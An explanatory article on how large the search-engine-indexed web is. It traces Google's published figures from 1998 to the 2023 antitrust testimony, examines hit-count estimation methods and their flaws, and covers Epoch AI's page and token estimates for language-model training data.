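# How large is the web that search engines index? Estimates in pages and in tokens

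## What it means for a page to be indexed

The indexed web is the set of pages that search engines have stored and can return as results. Nobody outside the search companies can count those pages, and estimates range from a few billion to hundreds of billions. Larger figures, up to Google's 130 trillion, are counts of web addresses that Google has discovered, and it stores only a small part of what it discovers.

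In practice the question is mostly about Google. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in a commentary on the US antitrust case against Google that the company's index appears to be at least ten times larger than its nearest rival's. People who estimate the size of the indexed web therefore tend to estimate Google's index and use that figure for the whole.

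### From address to index

Suppose somebody publishes a blog post about patching a bicycle tyre. The web has no central registry of pages, so Google has to find the post's address (its URL). According to Google's guide to its search engine, this usually happens when a page Google already knows, such as the blog's category page, links to the new post, or when the blog's owner submits a sitemap, a file listing the site's pages. Either way, Google adds the address to its list of known URLs but does not yet have the text of the post.

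Next, a program named Googlebot may or may not download the page. Google's *Optimize your crawl budget*, a guide for the owners of large sites, explains that Google limits the load it puts on each site, raising the limit when the server responds quickly and lowering it when the server slows down. Googlebot makes more visits to pages that are popular or change often. The blog's owner can also forbid the download with a robots.txt file, which gives instructions to crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically). If Googlebot downloads the post, it opens the page in a version of the Chrome browser and runs any scripts, because on many sites the text appears only after the scripts have run.

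Google then decides whether the page is worth keeping. It groups pages with similar content into a cluster and picks the most representative one, which it calls the canonical page. If our blogger copied the post from a cycling magazine, the magazine's version may well be the one that appears in search results. Google can still show the cluster's other pages in special cases, such as to someone searching on a phone, so a count could differ depending on whether it includes one page per cluster or every address in it.

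Search engines also leave out pages because of low quality. Pandu Nayak, a vice president of search at Google, testified in October 2023 that the amount of spam on the web is "frankly quite shocking" and that an index full of it would not help users, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24* (2023). But he said Google does want to index many pages that no searcher has ever clicked on, because they may answer rare and very specific queries.

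If the post gets through all these steps, Google enters its words in an inverted index. Nayak compared this to the index at the back of a book, which lists each word with all the pages it occurs on. Google adds the post to the lists for "bicycle", "tyre" and the other words in it. When a user searches for "bicycle" and "tyre", the engine finds the pages that are on both lists and ranks them. The search is fast because the engine does not have to read through any pages at that moment. The length of a word's list is the number of indexed pages that contain the word, and outsiders have used this to estimate the size of the whole index.

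Because pages drop out along the way, known URLs, fetched pages and indexed pages are three different totals. Google's *Page indexing report*, a tool that shows site owners what happened to the addresses on their site, has labels for the various cases:

| Google's label | Known? | Fetched? | Indexed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered - currently not indexed | Yes | No | No |
| URL blocked by robots.txt | Yes | No | Almost never |
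| Not found (404) | Yes | Tried, but no page there | No |
| Crawled - currently not indexed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duplicate without user-selected canonical | Yes | Yes | No, another copy stands in for it |
| Page is indexed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indexed, though blocked by robots.txt | Yes | No | Yes |

The last row is an unusual case. Google's help page *Indexing* defines an indexed page as one that Googlebot has visited, analysed and stored, but it also allows for pages that Google indexes without access to their content. Google knows about such a page only through the pages that link to it, so the page is in the index but contributes almost no text.

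The gap between known and indexed pages also widens with time. Google "won't forget a URL that it knows about", according to its crawl guide, although it tries dead addresses less and less often. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections*, compared 15 crawls of German university websites from 2013 to 2021 and estimated that about 27% of the addresses turn over each year, which means that half are gone in a little over two years. University sites may not be typical, but at that rate a list that never drops an address would consist mostly of dead ones after a decade, even if the number of live pages stayed the same. This is one reason not to treat a count of known URLs as the size of the web.

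The word "indexed" is also imprecise. Stanford NLP Group's *Index size and estimation*, part of a 2008 textbook on information retrieval, says that search engines generally index only the first few thousand words of a page. They also split their indexes into tiers and don't search every tier for every query, so a page deep inside a website may turn up only when the user restricts the search to that site. The textbook concludes that "there is no single measure of index size".

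### Why the web has no definite number of pages

The whole web has no definite size, so an index's size cannot be given as a share of it. The textbook's example is Yahoo, whose server at the time returned a valid page for any address that began with yahoo.com/, whatever followed. A server that cannot find a page should send the error code 404, which a crawler can recognise. Yahoo's server instead sent an ordinary page with a message that the requested page did not exist, which is called a "soft 404". A crawler that requested a million made-up Yahoo addresses would therefore have collected a million pages.

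Some spammers do this on purpose by building "spider traps", which generate new pages without end to keep a crawler on their site. Far more often the cause is ordinary web design. An online shop may let customers filter a list of dresses by colour and sort it by price, with a separate address for every combination. Ten on-or-off filters give 1,024 addresses for one list, before any sorting. Google's help pages describe a shoe shop where two addresses lead to the same content and differ only in whether the colour or the size comes first.

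People who run crawlers mostly treat the question of the web's total size as a bit of a joke. Allison (2025) asked on a mailing list, in *CC as % of the web?*, what share of the open web one large public archive covers, and Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh answered "0%, to quite a few decimal places". He explained that servers now generate most pages on request and tailor them to the visitor's country, cookies and so on. Behrendt (2022) had earlier asked much the same question in *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, and Thompson replied in that thread that the total text servers send out during a given period must be finite. But nobody has a practical way to measure it.

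A bounded piece of the web is more tractable. The German study took a crawler with fixed starting points, about 150 universities, and fixed rules. Such a crawler can reach some finite number of addresses, N. Each crawl collects M of them, so it covers a share *c* = M/N. M is known and N is not. Now compare two crawls. If they took place at the same moment and each drew its addresses at random, a share *c* of the first would turn up again in the second. If *t* years pass in between, only some of the addresses survive, and the expected overlap falls to

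*c* × α^*t*

where α is the share of addresses that survives one year. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line. Its slope gives α and its starting height gives *c*. Paris and colleagues fitted the line and found α to be about 0.73 and *c* about 0.46. Each crawl stopped at roughly 100 million records, so the crawler could have reached something over 200 million addresses, on the websites of 150 universities.

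That number is uncertain, mainly because the method assumes random draws. Real crawlers favour pages with many links pointing to them. If they keep returning to the same well-connected pages, the overlap is too high and the estimate of N is too low. Common Crawl (2026) has since described follow-up work in which three of its engineers fitted the simple model in two ways and got conflicting answers. They could reconcile the answers by assuming a stable core of pages surrounded by a shell that changes faster. The count therefore depends on a model even for a small, well-defined part of the web.

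Duplicates complicate the count further. Stanford NLP Group's *Near-duplicates and shingling*, from the same textbook, cites estimates that as many as 40% of web pages are copies of other pages, many of them legitimate. In November 2022 Gary Illyes of Google showed a slide that put the figure at 60% of the internet. It is not clear what Google counts as a duplicate, as the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable (2022) noted. The term could cover exact copies, near matches or just pages on similar topics. The second figure may be higher because the web became more repetitive or because the definition changed.

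The number of pages in an index depends on how the search engine defines a duplicate. The engine can find exact copies by computing a short fingerprint of each page and keeping only one page per fingerprint. Two copies of a news story with different dates at the top have different fingerprints, so the engine has to measure how much text they share and set a threshold for counting them as duplicates. If the threshold requires more shared text, more near-copies stay in the index and the page count rises, but the index holds hardly any more information.

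### Text that crawlers cannot reach

The deep web is the part of the web that search engines cannot reach, mostly because it requires a login. Googlebot never supplies a username or password, so private messages, closed groups and subscriber-only archives stay out of the index unless the site's owner chooses to let Googlebot in, as some do. Unlike the unlimited pages described above, much of the deep web is text that people wrote.

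### Common Crawl and tokens

Search companies do not publish their indexes, so researchers who want to know what an average web page contains usually use Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has crawled the web since 2008 and gives the results away. Its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *Blog*. Most open training datasets for language models start from this archive. Common Crawl's *About* page reports that filtered versions of it supplied more than 80% of the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The page also cites a Mozilla Foundation study in which at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on the archive.

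Each monthly crawl is a sample. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that 0.7 billion of that crawl's 2.14 billion pages came from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. About a third of the addresses were therefore still new after more than fifteen years of crawling. Rich Skrenta, the organisation's director, called the web "fractally infinite" in the 2025 mailing-list thread and said that aggressive crawling tends to end in "endless pools of unhelpful content".

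Common Crawl's home page gives a much larger total, over 300 billion pages across all its crawls. This is similar in size to the larger estimates of Google's index but measures something different. Crawlers return to the same pages, and Common Crawl's statistics count captures (each download of a page), unique URLs and unique content separately. If the 300 billion figure counts captures, it includes a page fetched in ten different months ten times, whereas a search index would normally hold that page once.

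AI researchers measure text in tokens, the units that a language model reads. A token is usually a word or a piece of one. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), a paper from the research group Epoch AI, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate that a token is about 0.8 of an English word, or 4 bytes of plain text. A 1,000-word blog post would be about 1,250 tokens. A page count alone is a poor measure of how much text there is, because one page may hold a single line and another a whole book.

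Developers have improved language models largely by training them on more text, which they count in tokens. Forecasting when they will run short therefore requires an estimate of the supply in tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, and projected that training datasets would grow to the size of the usable stock between 2026 and 2032. They chose the indexed web because it approximates the text that anybody can collect. As a check, they estimated how much text internet users upload each year and added up the years, which gave 3,100 trillion tokens with the deep web included, about six times as much.

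Training datasets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year in the data that Villalobos and colleagues used. As long as that pace holds, even a tenfold error in the estimated size of the indexed web moves the forecast date by less than three years.

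## What search companies have said about their size

Until 2005, Google regularly announced how many items its index held. The much larger figures it has published since 2008, from one trillion to 130 trillion, are counts of known URLs. Journalists have repeatedly mistaken these counts for the size of the index, which Google now describes only as "hundreds of billions" of pages.

| Date | Google's figure | What it counts |
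|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 26 million | Pages in the first index |
| 2000 | 1 billion | Web pages and partially indexed URLs |
| December 2001 | 3 billion | Web pages, images and newsgroup messages |
| February 2004 | 6 billion | The same mixture, including 4.28 billion web pages |
| September 2005 | 8.17 billion | Web pages in the index, by a conservative count |
| July 2008 | 1 trillion | Known URLs, without exact duplicates |
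| August 2012 | 30 trillion | Known URLs |
| November 2016 | 130 trillion | Known URLs |
| October 2023 | Hundreds of billions | Documents in the index |

### The count on the home page

Search companies advertised the size of their indexes before Google existed. AltaVista opened in December 1995 with 21 million pages, when its rivals had one or two million, according to *End Of Size Wars?*, a September 2005 article in Search Engine Watch. At that time a bigger index gave people a better chance of finding something obscure, but competing on size also tempted companies to inflate their numbers. Lycos, another early engine, quoted the number of pages it "knew" about, including pages that nobody could find by searching. This annoyed its competitor Excite so much that Excite published a guide to counting URLs.

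Google's first billion URLs, in 2000, consisted of 560 million web pages and 500 million "partially indexed URLs", as InternetNews' *Google Launches Super Search Engine* reported at the time. Search Engine Watch describes partially indexed documents as ones that Google had not indexed but could still show in results. So nearly half of the billion may have contributed very little text.

The next two announcements counted other things along with web pages. Google (2001) advertised 3 billion "documents", which included images and messages from newsgroups, the discussion boards of the early internet. Google (2004) gave a breakdown of its 6 billion "items": 4.28 billion web pages, 880 million images, 845 million newsgroup messages and some information about books. Only the 4.28 billion can be compared with the count of web pages on Google's home page.

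On 2 August 2005 Google's home page read "Searching 8,058,044,651 web pages" (archived copy, Google 2005). Google told Search Engine Watch that this exact-looking figure was its most conservative estimate and left out partially indexed pages. With those included, the total was perhaps 9 to 11 billion. Google's search results also suggested that the official count was low. In September the home page gave 8.17 billion pages, but a search for "the" returned 8.64 billion results, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google to Increase Index Size Again?*. That search should have returned fewer results than the total, since many pages are not in English.

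By then Google was publicly arguing with Yahoo. In August 2005 Yahoo announced that its index held 19.2 billion web documents, along with 1.6 billion images and more than 50 million sound and video files, according to BetaNews' *Yahoo Search Index Doubles Google*. This was more than twice the number of pages Google listed on its home page, and Google's executives did not believe it. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said that an engine's pages should count only if they can come up for real queries and are "verified to be unique". KDnuggets' *In Silicon Valley, a Debate Over the Size of the Web* (2005) took this as suggesting that Yahoo had counted duplicates.

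Google removed the count from its home page on 26 September 2005. Marissa Mayer, then its director of consumer products, said that "the absolute numbers have become meaningless", as quoted in CBS News' *Google Stops Boasting Index Size*. She still claimed that Google's index was three times larger than its rivals' and 1,000 times larger than its own first index. These claims seem inconsistent with Yahoo's figure. If Google's first index had 26 million pages, the new one had 26 billion, and a third of that is less than 9 billion, under half of what Yahoo had announced. Google may have been using a larger figure for its first index, which CBS News puts at 25 to 65 million pages, or it may not have accepted Yahoo's way of counting.

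Eckart Walther, a vice president at Yahoo, told Search Engine Watch that neither Yahoo nor Google could work out how many documents the other had. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Grows Index Size* (2005) quoted Google's statement on a help page that published size figures were "no longer easily comparable".

### From one trillion to 130 trillion

On 25 July 2008 Google announced that the systems it uses to follow links had found one trillion unique URLs. This count excluded exact duplicates, and Google said the web was growing by several billion pages a day. Google also said it had no time to look at all the pages and did not index every one, because many were similar to each other or generated automatically. For example, a crawler could follow the "next day" link in a web calendar forever. Siva Vaidhyanathan's blog The Googlization of Everything (2008) reprinted the whole announcement.

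Despite this, ITPro's *Google says the web hits a trillion pages* told readers that Google's index had reached a trillion. Danny Sullivan, a journalist who had covered search engines since the 1990s, complained in Search Engine Land's *Google “Knows” About 1 Trillion Web Items* that Google had revived Lycos's habit of talking about pages it merely knew about.

Amit Singhal, Google's head of search, raised the number to 30 trillion URLs in August 2012. He also said that Google crawled over 20 billion pages on an average day, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Handles 100 Billion Searches a Month*. The Next Web's *Google opens up about the future of search* (2012) gave the same two figures. At 20 billion a day, Google would need 1,500 days, or just over four years, to fetch 30 trillion pages once. In practice it would take far longer, because crawlers spend much of their time revisiting pages.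 Google therefore cannot have had a recent copy of every page on its list.

*Billions of times a day in the blink of an eye* (Hubert, 2013) introduced a Google website named "How Search Works", which described the web as "over 30 trillion individual pages", as quoted in eWeek's *Google explains how search actually works*. Singhal had given the same number a few months earlier, but for URLs. Two URLs can lead to the same page, and some lead nowhere, so the new wording made the figure sound like a firmer count of pages than it was.

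The figure of 30 trillion pages is easy to misread as the size of Google's index. VentureBeat's *How do you run 100 billion web searches a month?* reported that Google stored information about all 30 trillion pages in an index of 100 million gigabytes. That is about 3.3 kilobytes per page, enough for some 670 words of plain text and nothing else. Google might have managed this by keeping only a little information about most of the pages, but then most of them would not be indexed in the ordinary sense.

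In November 2016 Google changed the number on the site to 130 trillion. Search Engine Roundtable (2016) reported this as the number of pages Google had indexed. Gary Illyes of Google corrected it on Twitter, writing that "the web that we see is that big, not Google's index." Search Engine Roundtable added his correction but kept its original statement that Google had apparently added over 100 trillion pages to its index. *Google's search knows about over 130 trillion pages*, which the site's founder, Barry Schwartz, wrote for another trade site, has a postscript explaining that the number covers what Google is aware of.

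The growth rate also suggests that Google had never opened most of these addresses. The count rose from 30 trillion to 130 trillion between August 2012 and November 2016, an increase of more than 60 billion addresses a day. That is about three times as many pages as Singhal said Google crawled daily. Google may have sped up its crawling in those years, but it would have had to crawl more than three times as fast just to visit each new address once. Some of the growth is also accumulation, because Google keeps dead addresses on its list.

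The 130 trillion figure dates from 2016. Google later removed it from its site, as Search Engine Roundtable noted in January 2018.

### Hundreds of billions

Google now describes its index much more vaguely. Its page about how search organises information says the index "covers" hundreds of billions of pages and takes up "well over" 100 million gigabytes. An earlier version of the page had "contains" instead of "covers", with the same two figures.

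Taken literally, "hundreds of billions" means between 200 billion and just under a trillion pages. Epoch AI's estimate of 250 billion fits that range, but so would an estimate of 900 billion. If the phrase is right, the index is far larger than the 8 billion pages of 2005 and far smaller than the 130 trillion known URLs.

The figure in gigabytes may not be a useful second measure of the index, because it has hardly changed since 2010. In June of that year, Google's *Our new search index* (2010) announced Caffeine, an indexing system that took up nearly 100 million gigabytes and grew by hundreds of thousands of gigabytes a day. At 200,000 gigabytes a day, it would have doubled in 500 days if Google had deleted nothing. Google now gives the size as "well over" 100 million gigabytes. It may delete old material almost as fast as it adds new material, or it may have left an old number in place,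 since "well over" would stay true as the index grew.

This storage may not all be for web pages. Google says on the same page that it has several indexes, including ones for books from major libraries, public transport times and data from bodies such as the World Bank. It does not give separate sizes for them, so dividing the total gigabytes by the size of an average web page would not give a reliable page count, even if the total were up to date.

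### The 400 billion figure

The most detailed public account of Google's index comes from Pandu Nayak's testimony on 18 October 2023 in the US government's antitrust case against the company. Google's own lawyer questioned him under oath that morning. Nayak said there were trillions of documents on the web and that Google had created an "index of hundreds of billions of documents", according to the transcript from the US District Court for the District of Columbia. This matches the company's website.

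Kenneth Dintzer, a Justice Department lawyer, cross-examined Nayak. Dintzer said that the index was about 400 billion documents in 2020 and asked whether that was right. Nayak replied, "I don't know the specific number, but maybe." The exchange is recorded in the afternoon session of the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023).

The 400 billion figure came from the opposing lawyer, and Nayak neither confirmed nor denied it. He may not have known it, since his main job was ranking results. People now often quote the number as Nayak's or Google's. Zyppy's *How Many Pages Is Google’s Search Index Size?*, for example, presents the questioning as a break in Google's usual secrecy.

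Dintzer probably took the 400 billion figure from a document. The government had obtained internal Google documents for the trial, the two sides had gone over confidential material together before the afternoon session, and Google's lawyers did not object to the question. But Dintzer did not name a document, so nobody outside the case can tell what the figure counts.

Even the word "document" is ambiguous, because Google uses it both for a web page and for the version of the page that Google constructs and keeps in its database, according to notes of a later call with Nayak, in the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025).

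The figure is also for 2020 only. Nayak agreed that the number of documents had fallen during some period but gave no dates. When Dintzer asked whether the index's capacity had grown in the past three years, Nayak said he did not know of a specific change. The index may therefore have held more or fewer than 400 billion documents by the time of the trial, and its size may have changed since.

### Why an index can shrink

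Nayak had explained the decrease that morning. Google has a certain amount of storage for its index, and the average document has grown over the years, so fewer documents fit. Google also stores more information about each document than it used to. According to descriptions that Search Engine Roundtable (2025) collected from a later ruling in the case, this extra information includes an identification number for each document, time stamps, a spam score and measures of how popular the page is with users.

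Suppose that Google's index has 100 million gigabytes of storage and that each document takes up an average of 250 kilobytes, including the extra information. The index then holds 400 billion documents. If the average rises to 300 kilobytes and Google buys no more storage, the index holds about 333 billion, a sixth fewer, even though the web has not shrunk.

It is therefore hard to tell from a falling page count whether the amount of indexed text also fell. The index could hold as much text as before on fewer pages if documents grew because people wrote longer articles, but the text would have shrunk along with the page count if the growth came from added code. Nayak said only that website owners had been creating larger documents "in various ways".

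He denied that the changes had harmed search quality overall. He told Dintzer that Google can fit in more useful information by removing junk. But he accepted that the decrease had concerned Google's engineers, who want the index to be comprehensive.

### Google's comparison with Bing

Google also compares its index with that of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, using a method Nayak described in court. Google takes a large, representative sample of search queries and checks what fraction of Bing's results are in its own index, then how many of Google's results are in Bing's. Most of Bing's results were in Google's index, but there was a "meaningful gap" in Bing's coverage of Google's results. The gap was wider for rare queries than for popular ones.

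The fractions are confidential, and Google's lawyer reminded Nayak not to read any out. An outsider who had them could roughly estimate the relative size of the two indexes. If 90% of Bing's results were in Google's index and 45% of Google's were in Bing's, for example, the shared pages would make up 90% of Bing's index and 45% of Google's. Google's index would therefore be twice as large as Bing's.

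Search results are not a random sample of each index, as this calculation requires. Engines rank popular, well-regarded pages first, and both companies are most likely to have those pages. The calculation would therefore tend to understate the difference between the two indexes, as the wider gap on rare queries also suggests. A ratio also would not give the number of pages in either index unless the size of one was already known.

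The court case may allow outsiders to count the pages in Google's index. In September 2025 the judge ordered Google to give qualified competitors a one-time release of some of its index data, including a list of the web pages it has crawled, when it added or updated them, and their spam scores, according to FindLaw. The release does not include the pages themselves, according to Tech Policy Press' *US courts remedies not enough*, so competitors would still have to crawl them. A competitor could count the entries in Google's list. But Google also crawls pages that it decides not to index, so the competitor would need to know whether the list includes those before treating the total as the size of the index.

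## Estimates made from search result counts

Researchers outside the search companies have mostly estimated the size of Google's index from its hit counts, the number of results Google reports for each query. One team's estimates varied between 2 billion and 49 billion pages from 2006 to 2015, with no steady growth. In 2024 Epoch AI used the same method and got 250 billion pages. The method works fairly well on collections of web pages of known size. But Google's hit counts are rough estimates, so a change in how Google counts results can look like a change in the size of its index.

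### Comparing one engine with another

The earliest method used the overlap between search engines rather than hit counts. In 1997 Krishna Bharat and Andrei Broder measured the overlap between pairs of engines, much as Google has since done with its own index and Bing's. They combined the overlaps with the sizes that the companies declared and got a total of about 200 million pages. *The Indexable Web is More than 11.5 Billion Pages* (Gulli and Signorini, 2005) reports similar measurements for Google, Yahoo, MSN and Ask, made with 438,141 one-word queries in 75 languages. Google had on average about 68% of the pages in a rival's index. If it also had 68% of all the pages that engines could index, its declared 8 billion pages would imply a total of 11.7 billion. Gulli and Signorini combined the figures for all four engines and got 11.5 billion. They had to trust the declared sizes, and they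 assumed that each engine had chosen its pages independently. A shared preference for well-known pages would make their total too low, as in the German crawl study.

### Estimating an index from word frequencies

van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder (2016), in *Estimating search engine index size variability*, avoided declared sizes by looking at how common certain words are. If a word occurs on half of all web pages, and Google reports a million results for it, then Google's index should hold about two million pages. To use this idea, they needed to know what share of web pages contains a given word.

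They measured this on a sample. In the spring of 2006 they picked 761,817 addresses at random from DMOZ, a directory of websites that people had selected by hand, and downloaded the pages. After they removed dead addresses and other unusable pages, 531,624 were left, with an average of 478 words each. For any word, they could then count its document frequency, the number of pages that contain it at least once. Each word gives its own estimate:

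index size = hit count × 531,624 ÷ document frequency in the sample

The word "the" is on 359,419 of the pages, or 67.6%. The share is this low partly because the directory includes pages in other languages. If Google reports 14.1 billion results for "the", dividing by 0.676 gives an index of 20.9 billion pages. The project's website, *The size of the World Wide Web (The Internet)*, uses the same example but gives an answer of 23.6 billion, which is the result of adding 67.6% to the hit count instead of dividing. The mistake may affect only the website's explanation and not the daily estimates.

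An estimate based on a single word is unreliable, especially if the word is rare. "Illini", the name of the University of Illinois's sports teams, is on only 86 pages of the sample, so each result Google reports for it stands for about 6,200 pages in the index. Another random sample could easily have had the word on 76 or 96 pages, which would change the estimate by more than a tenth. Common words don't have this problem, but their frequency depends heavily on the language and length of the pages.

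The team therefore used 28 "pivot words" from across the whole frequency range, from "the" and "of" through "basketball" to "chèque". Each word's frequency rank was about 1.6 times that of the word before. Their final estimate was the ordinary average of the 28 results.

### Tests on collections of known size

van den Bosch and colleagues tried the method on four collections that they could count:

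| Collection | Average words per document | Actual documents | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times articles | 837 | 1,234,426 | 2,789,696 | +126% |
| Reuters news stories | 295 | 453,844 | 422,271 | −7.0% |
| English Wikipedia | 447 | 2,112,923 | 2,189,790 | +3.6% |
| DMOZ pages kept out of the sample | 477 | 19,966 | 19,699 | −1.3% |

The large error for the New York Times is probably due largely to the length of its articles. They are on average 75% longer than the pages in the DMOZ sample, and a longer text is more likely to contain any given word. The formula counts the extra matches as extra articles. The estimate for Google's index would be too high for the same reason if web pages had become much longer since 2006. Villalobos and colleagues checked for such changes by measuring word frequencies on web pages from different years between 2013 and 2021. Their estimates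 varied by less than 10% with the year used.

The result for Wikipedia was good because errors cancelled out. The estimates from individual words averaged 2.2 million, with a standard deviation of 1.4 million. Common words, particularly "was", gave estimates that were too high, while rare ones such as "vielfalt" (German for "diversity") gave estimates that were too low. This was probably not just a lucky choice of words, because the team got closely matching averages from other sets of 28 words spaced in the same way.

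Several biases probably made the team's estimates for search engines too low. English is more common in DMOZ than on the web as a whole, so the method misses some pages in other languages. A search engine that indexes only the beginning of a long page will also report too few hits for words further down.

Another bias comes from the DMOZ pages, which probably have richer text than the average web page. The formula implies that this makes the estimates too low, although Van den Bosch and colleagues suggested it might make them too high. If "basketball" is on 1% of the DMOZ pages but only 0.5% of the pages in Google's index, the formula gives half the true size.

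None of the four tests involved a search engine. The researchers had the texts and could count exactly how many documents contained each word, but with Google they had to rely on the number it displayed.

### Nine years of daily estimates

Starting on 13 March 2006, a program sent the 28 words every day to Google and to Microsoft's search engine, now Bing, and read the hit counts from the results pages. The estimates for Google peaked at 49.4 billion pages in mid-December 2011, fell to a low of 1.96 billion on 24 November 2014, and were back up to 45.7 billion six weeks later. The team had thought they might see steady growth.

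van den Bosch and colleagues concluded that the index itself had varied, and that this explained most or all of the swings. They pointed out that estimates from very different words, such as "the", "basketball" and "illini", mostly rose and fell together, so the swings couldn't come from a few badly behaved words. They also collected the changes that the two companies had announced to their indexing and ranking systems. For Google, 20 of 24 changes coincided with a jump or step in the estimates, including the launch of the Caffeine indexing system in June 2010. For Bing it was 6 of 12.

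However, we would expect both of these if Google had changed only how it estimates hit counts. A new formula would affect every word at once, and Google could easily introduce one as part of a larger update. Some of the matching updates, such as Panda, were meant to rank low-quality sites lower, which doesn't require adding or removing pages. The paper also doesn't calculate how many matches to expect by chance, and there would be some in a graph with so many jumps.

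A few swings may come from the measurements themselves. The estimates for Google and Bing both peaked at the same time in October 2014. The researchers thought it highly unlikely that the web had grown from 20 to 30 billion pages in a few weeks, and it would also be odd for two competitors to expand their indexes at the same moment. The team had to repair its counting program whenever the layout of the results pages changed. According to the project's website, the program had only resumed counting on 17 September, after a ten-week gap. A fault in the program could explain the shared peak, although there is no direct evidence of one.

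### Why hit counts are unreliable

In principle, the hit count for a word is the number of pages listed for it in the inverted index, but search engines usually don't read the whole list. As van den Bosch and colleagues explain, an engine puts the best pages first, stops when it has found enough matches (say 1,000), and estimates the total from the part it has read.

Suppose an index holds 40 billion pages, and the engine finds 1,000 pages about basketball among the best 100,000. If it assumes the same 1% holds throughout the index, it reports 400 million results. If only 0.5% of the remaining pages mention basketball, the true number is about 200 million. If the engine read ten times as far before stopping, it would probably find a different share and report a different number, even though the index held the same pages. Google's formula is secret, so this is only an illustration.

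Pandu Nayak's testimony in the antitrust case supports the claim about stopping early. He told the judge that Google can't follow the lists to the end because they are too long, according to the afternoon transcript from the US District Court for the District of Columbia. Google therefore sorts the index so that likely good pages come first, and hopes that retrieving tens of thousands of pages will be enough. But Nayak was explaining how Google finds results, and he didn't discuss how it calculates hit counts.

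Danny Sullivan complained in Search Engine Land's *Why Google Can’t Count Results Properly* that excluding a word from a search could make Google report more results, which is impossible if the counts are right. Search Engine Roundtable's *Why Google's Results Number Doesn't Make Sense To Searchers* (2010) quotes Matt Cutts of Google as saying that excluding a word makes Google go deeper into its lists, which can produce "more accurate (and larger) results estimates". The estimates also depend on which data centre or index handles the search, so a hit count can change without any page entering or leaving the index.

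The errors can be very large. *A difference of a factor of 70,000 between hit counts and results* (Davis, 2015) describes a Google search for the phrase "it is you who are mad" on New Year's Day 2015. Google reported about 2,840,000 results but showed 40. On 19 January it reported 119,000 and showed 28. The numbers shown may be too low, because Google hides results that it considers very similar to others. But the reported count still fell by a factor of 24 in less than three weeks, about as large as the swing in the index estimates a few weeks earlier. Exact phrases may be harder to count than single words, so this doesn't prove that the counts for the pivot words had errors of the same size.

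The count can change between the first and last page of results for the same search. Font-Julian, Ontalba Ruipérez and Orduña Malea (2018), in *Hit count estimate variability for website-specific queries in search engines*, searched Google for pages from each of 100 websites about rare diseases. The median count was 313 on the first page of results and 145.5 on the last. For one site the count fell from 79,800 to 567. Much of the drop occurs because Google stops showing results after several hundred, so the last-page count isn't a reliable measure of a large site.

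In November 2024 Sullivan, who by then worked for Google, called its hit counts "really broad estimates", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains Why Its Hiding Results Count In Search* (2024).

The sharpest swings from 2006 to 2015 were therefore probably changes in the hit counts, not in the index. If the index had shrunk to 2 billion pages in November 2014, Google would have lost more than nine-tenths of it and restored it within weeks, and people would have noticed most of their search results were missing. Slower changes over months or years could reflect real changes in the index, but hit counts alone can't show whether they do.

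### Epoch AI's estimate of 250 billion pages

Villalobos and colleagues repeated the method for Epoch AI in 2024. They replaced the DMOZ sample with RefinedWeb, a large dataset of cleaned-up web pages from Common Crawl, and used 100 pivot words instead of 28. They took hit counts from Google's API, which lets software send searches directly, instead of the ordinary results page.

Each word gave a separate estimate of the index. The median was 250 billion pages and the mean was 330 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The interval reflects how much the estimates varied from word to word, but doesn't cover an error that affects all the words equally. If Google's API tripled every hit count, the median and both ends of the interval would be three times too high, and the spread of the estimates wouldn't reveal the error.

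Villalobos and colleagues noted that their estimate was much higher than those from 2006 to 2015. They attributed most of the difference to Google's API, which reported about twice as many results as Google's web page for the same searches. This discrepancy is another reason to distrust hit counts.

A factor of two also isn't enough to explain the gap. Halving the new estimate of 250 billion pages to correct for the API leaves 125 billion, which is still two and a half times the highest earlier estimate, 49.4 billion. Comparing means is fairer, because the earlier team took the mean of the estimates from their words, while 250 billion is a median. Half of Epoch's mean is 165 billion, more than three times the earlier peak.

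The rest of the gap could come from real growth after 2015, changes in Google's counting, or differences between the two samples of web pages, but nobody has separated these effects.

Villalobos and colleagues considered how a language bias would affect their figure. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, but one outside group put the English share of web content at around 20%. They calculated that if the lower share is right, the index could be up to 2.25 times their estimate, or about 560 billion pages.

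The rough agreement with Google's "hundreds of billions", or with the 400 billion documents mentioned in court, is weak evidence for the method, because it had given answers below 50 billion for nine years.

### Why the estimates don't grow

Villalobos and colleagues took the earlier results to mean that Google's index had stayed about the same size for a decade. This surprised them, because the number of internet users was growing by 1.8% a year and the number of Wikipedia pages by 2.6%. They suggested several explanations.

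One is link rot, the gradual disappearance of web pages. Most of the studies they cite found that between 2% and 16% of links break each year. If 10% of an index disappeared each year, the total would stay the same only if new pages replaced exactly that many, and there is no obvious reason why the two rates should match for ten years.

Google may also keep its index within a fixed size, to save money or for engineering reasons, by dropping less useful pages as better ones appear. This would explain a constant total without any coincidence, and it fits Nayak's testimony about limited storage.

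Finally, they suggest that Google and Common Crawl both concentrate on the West. Most of the recent growth in internet use has been elsewhere, so the estimates could miss many of the new pages.

The index may well also have grown even though the hit counts did not show it. Google listed about 8 billion pages in 2005 and spoke of hundreds of billions in 2023. Unless nearly all of that growth came after January 2015, the nine-year series should have shown a clear upward trend.

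### The end of the public counts

The project's website continued its daily estimates after the 2016 paper, using 50 words and a larger sample of over a million DMOZ pages. It added the estimates for Google and Bing and subtracted the overlap. Its last estimate, on 15 January 2025, was "at least 3.98 billion pages", about a sixtieth of Epoch's figure from the year before. The site lost access to Google's counts that day, so the estimate may leave out some or all of Google's pages.

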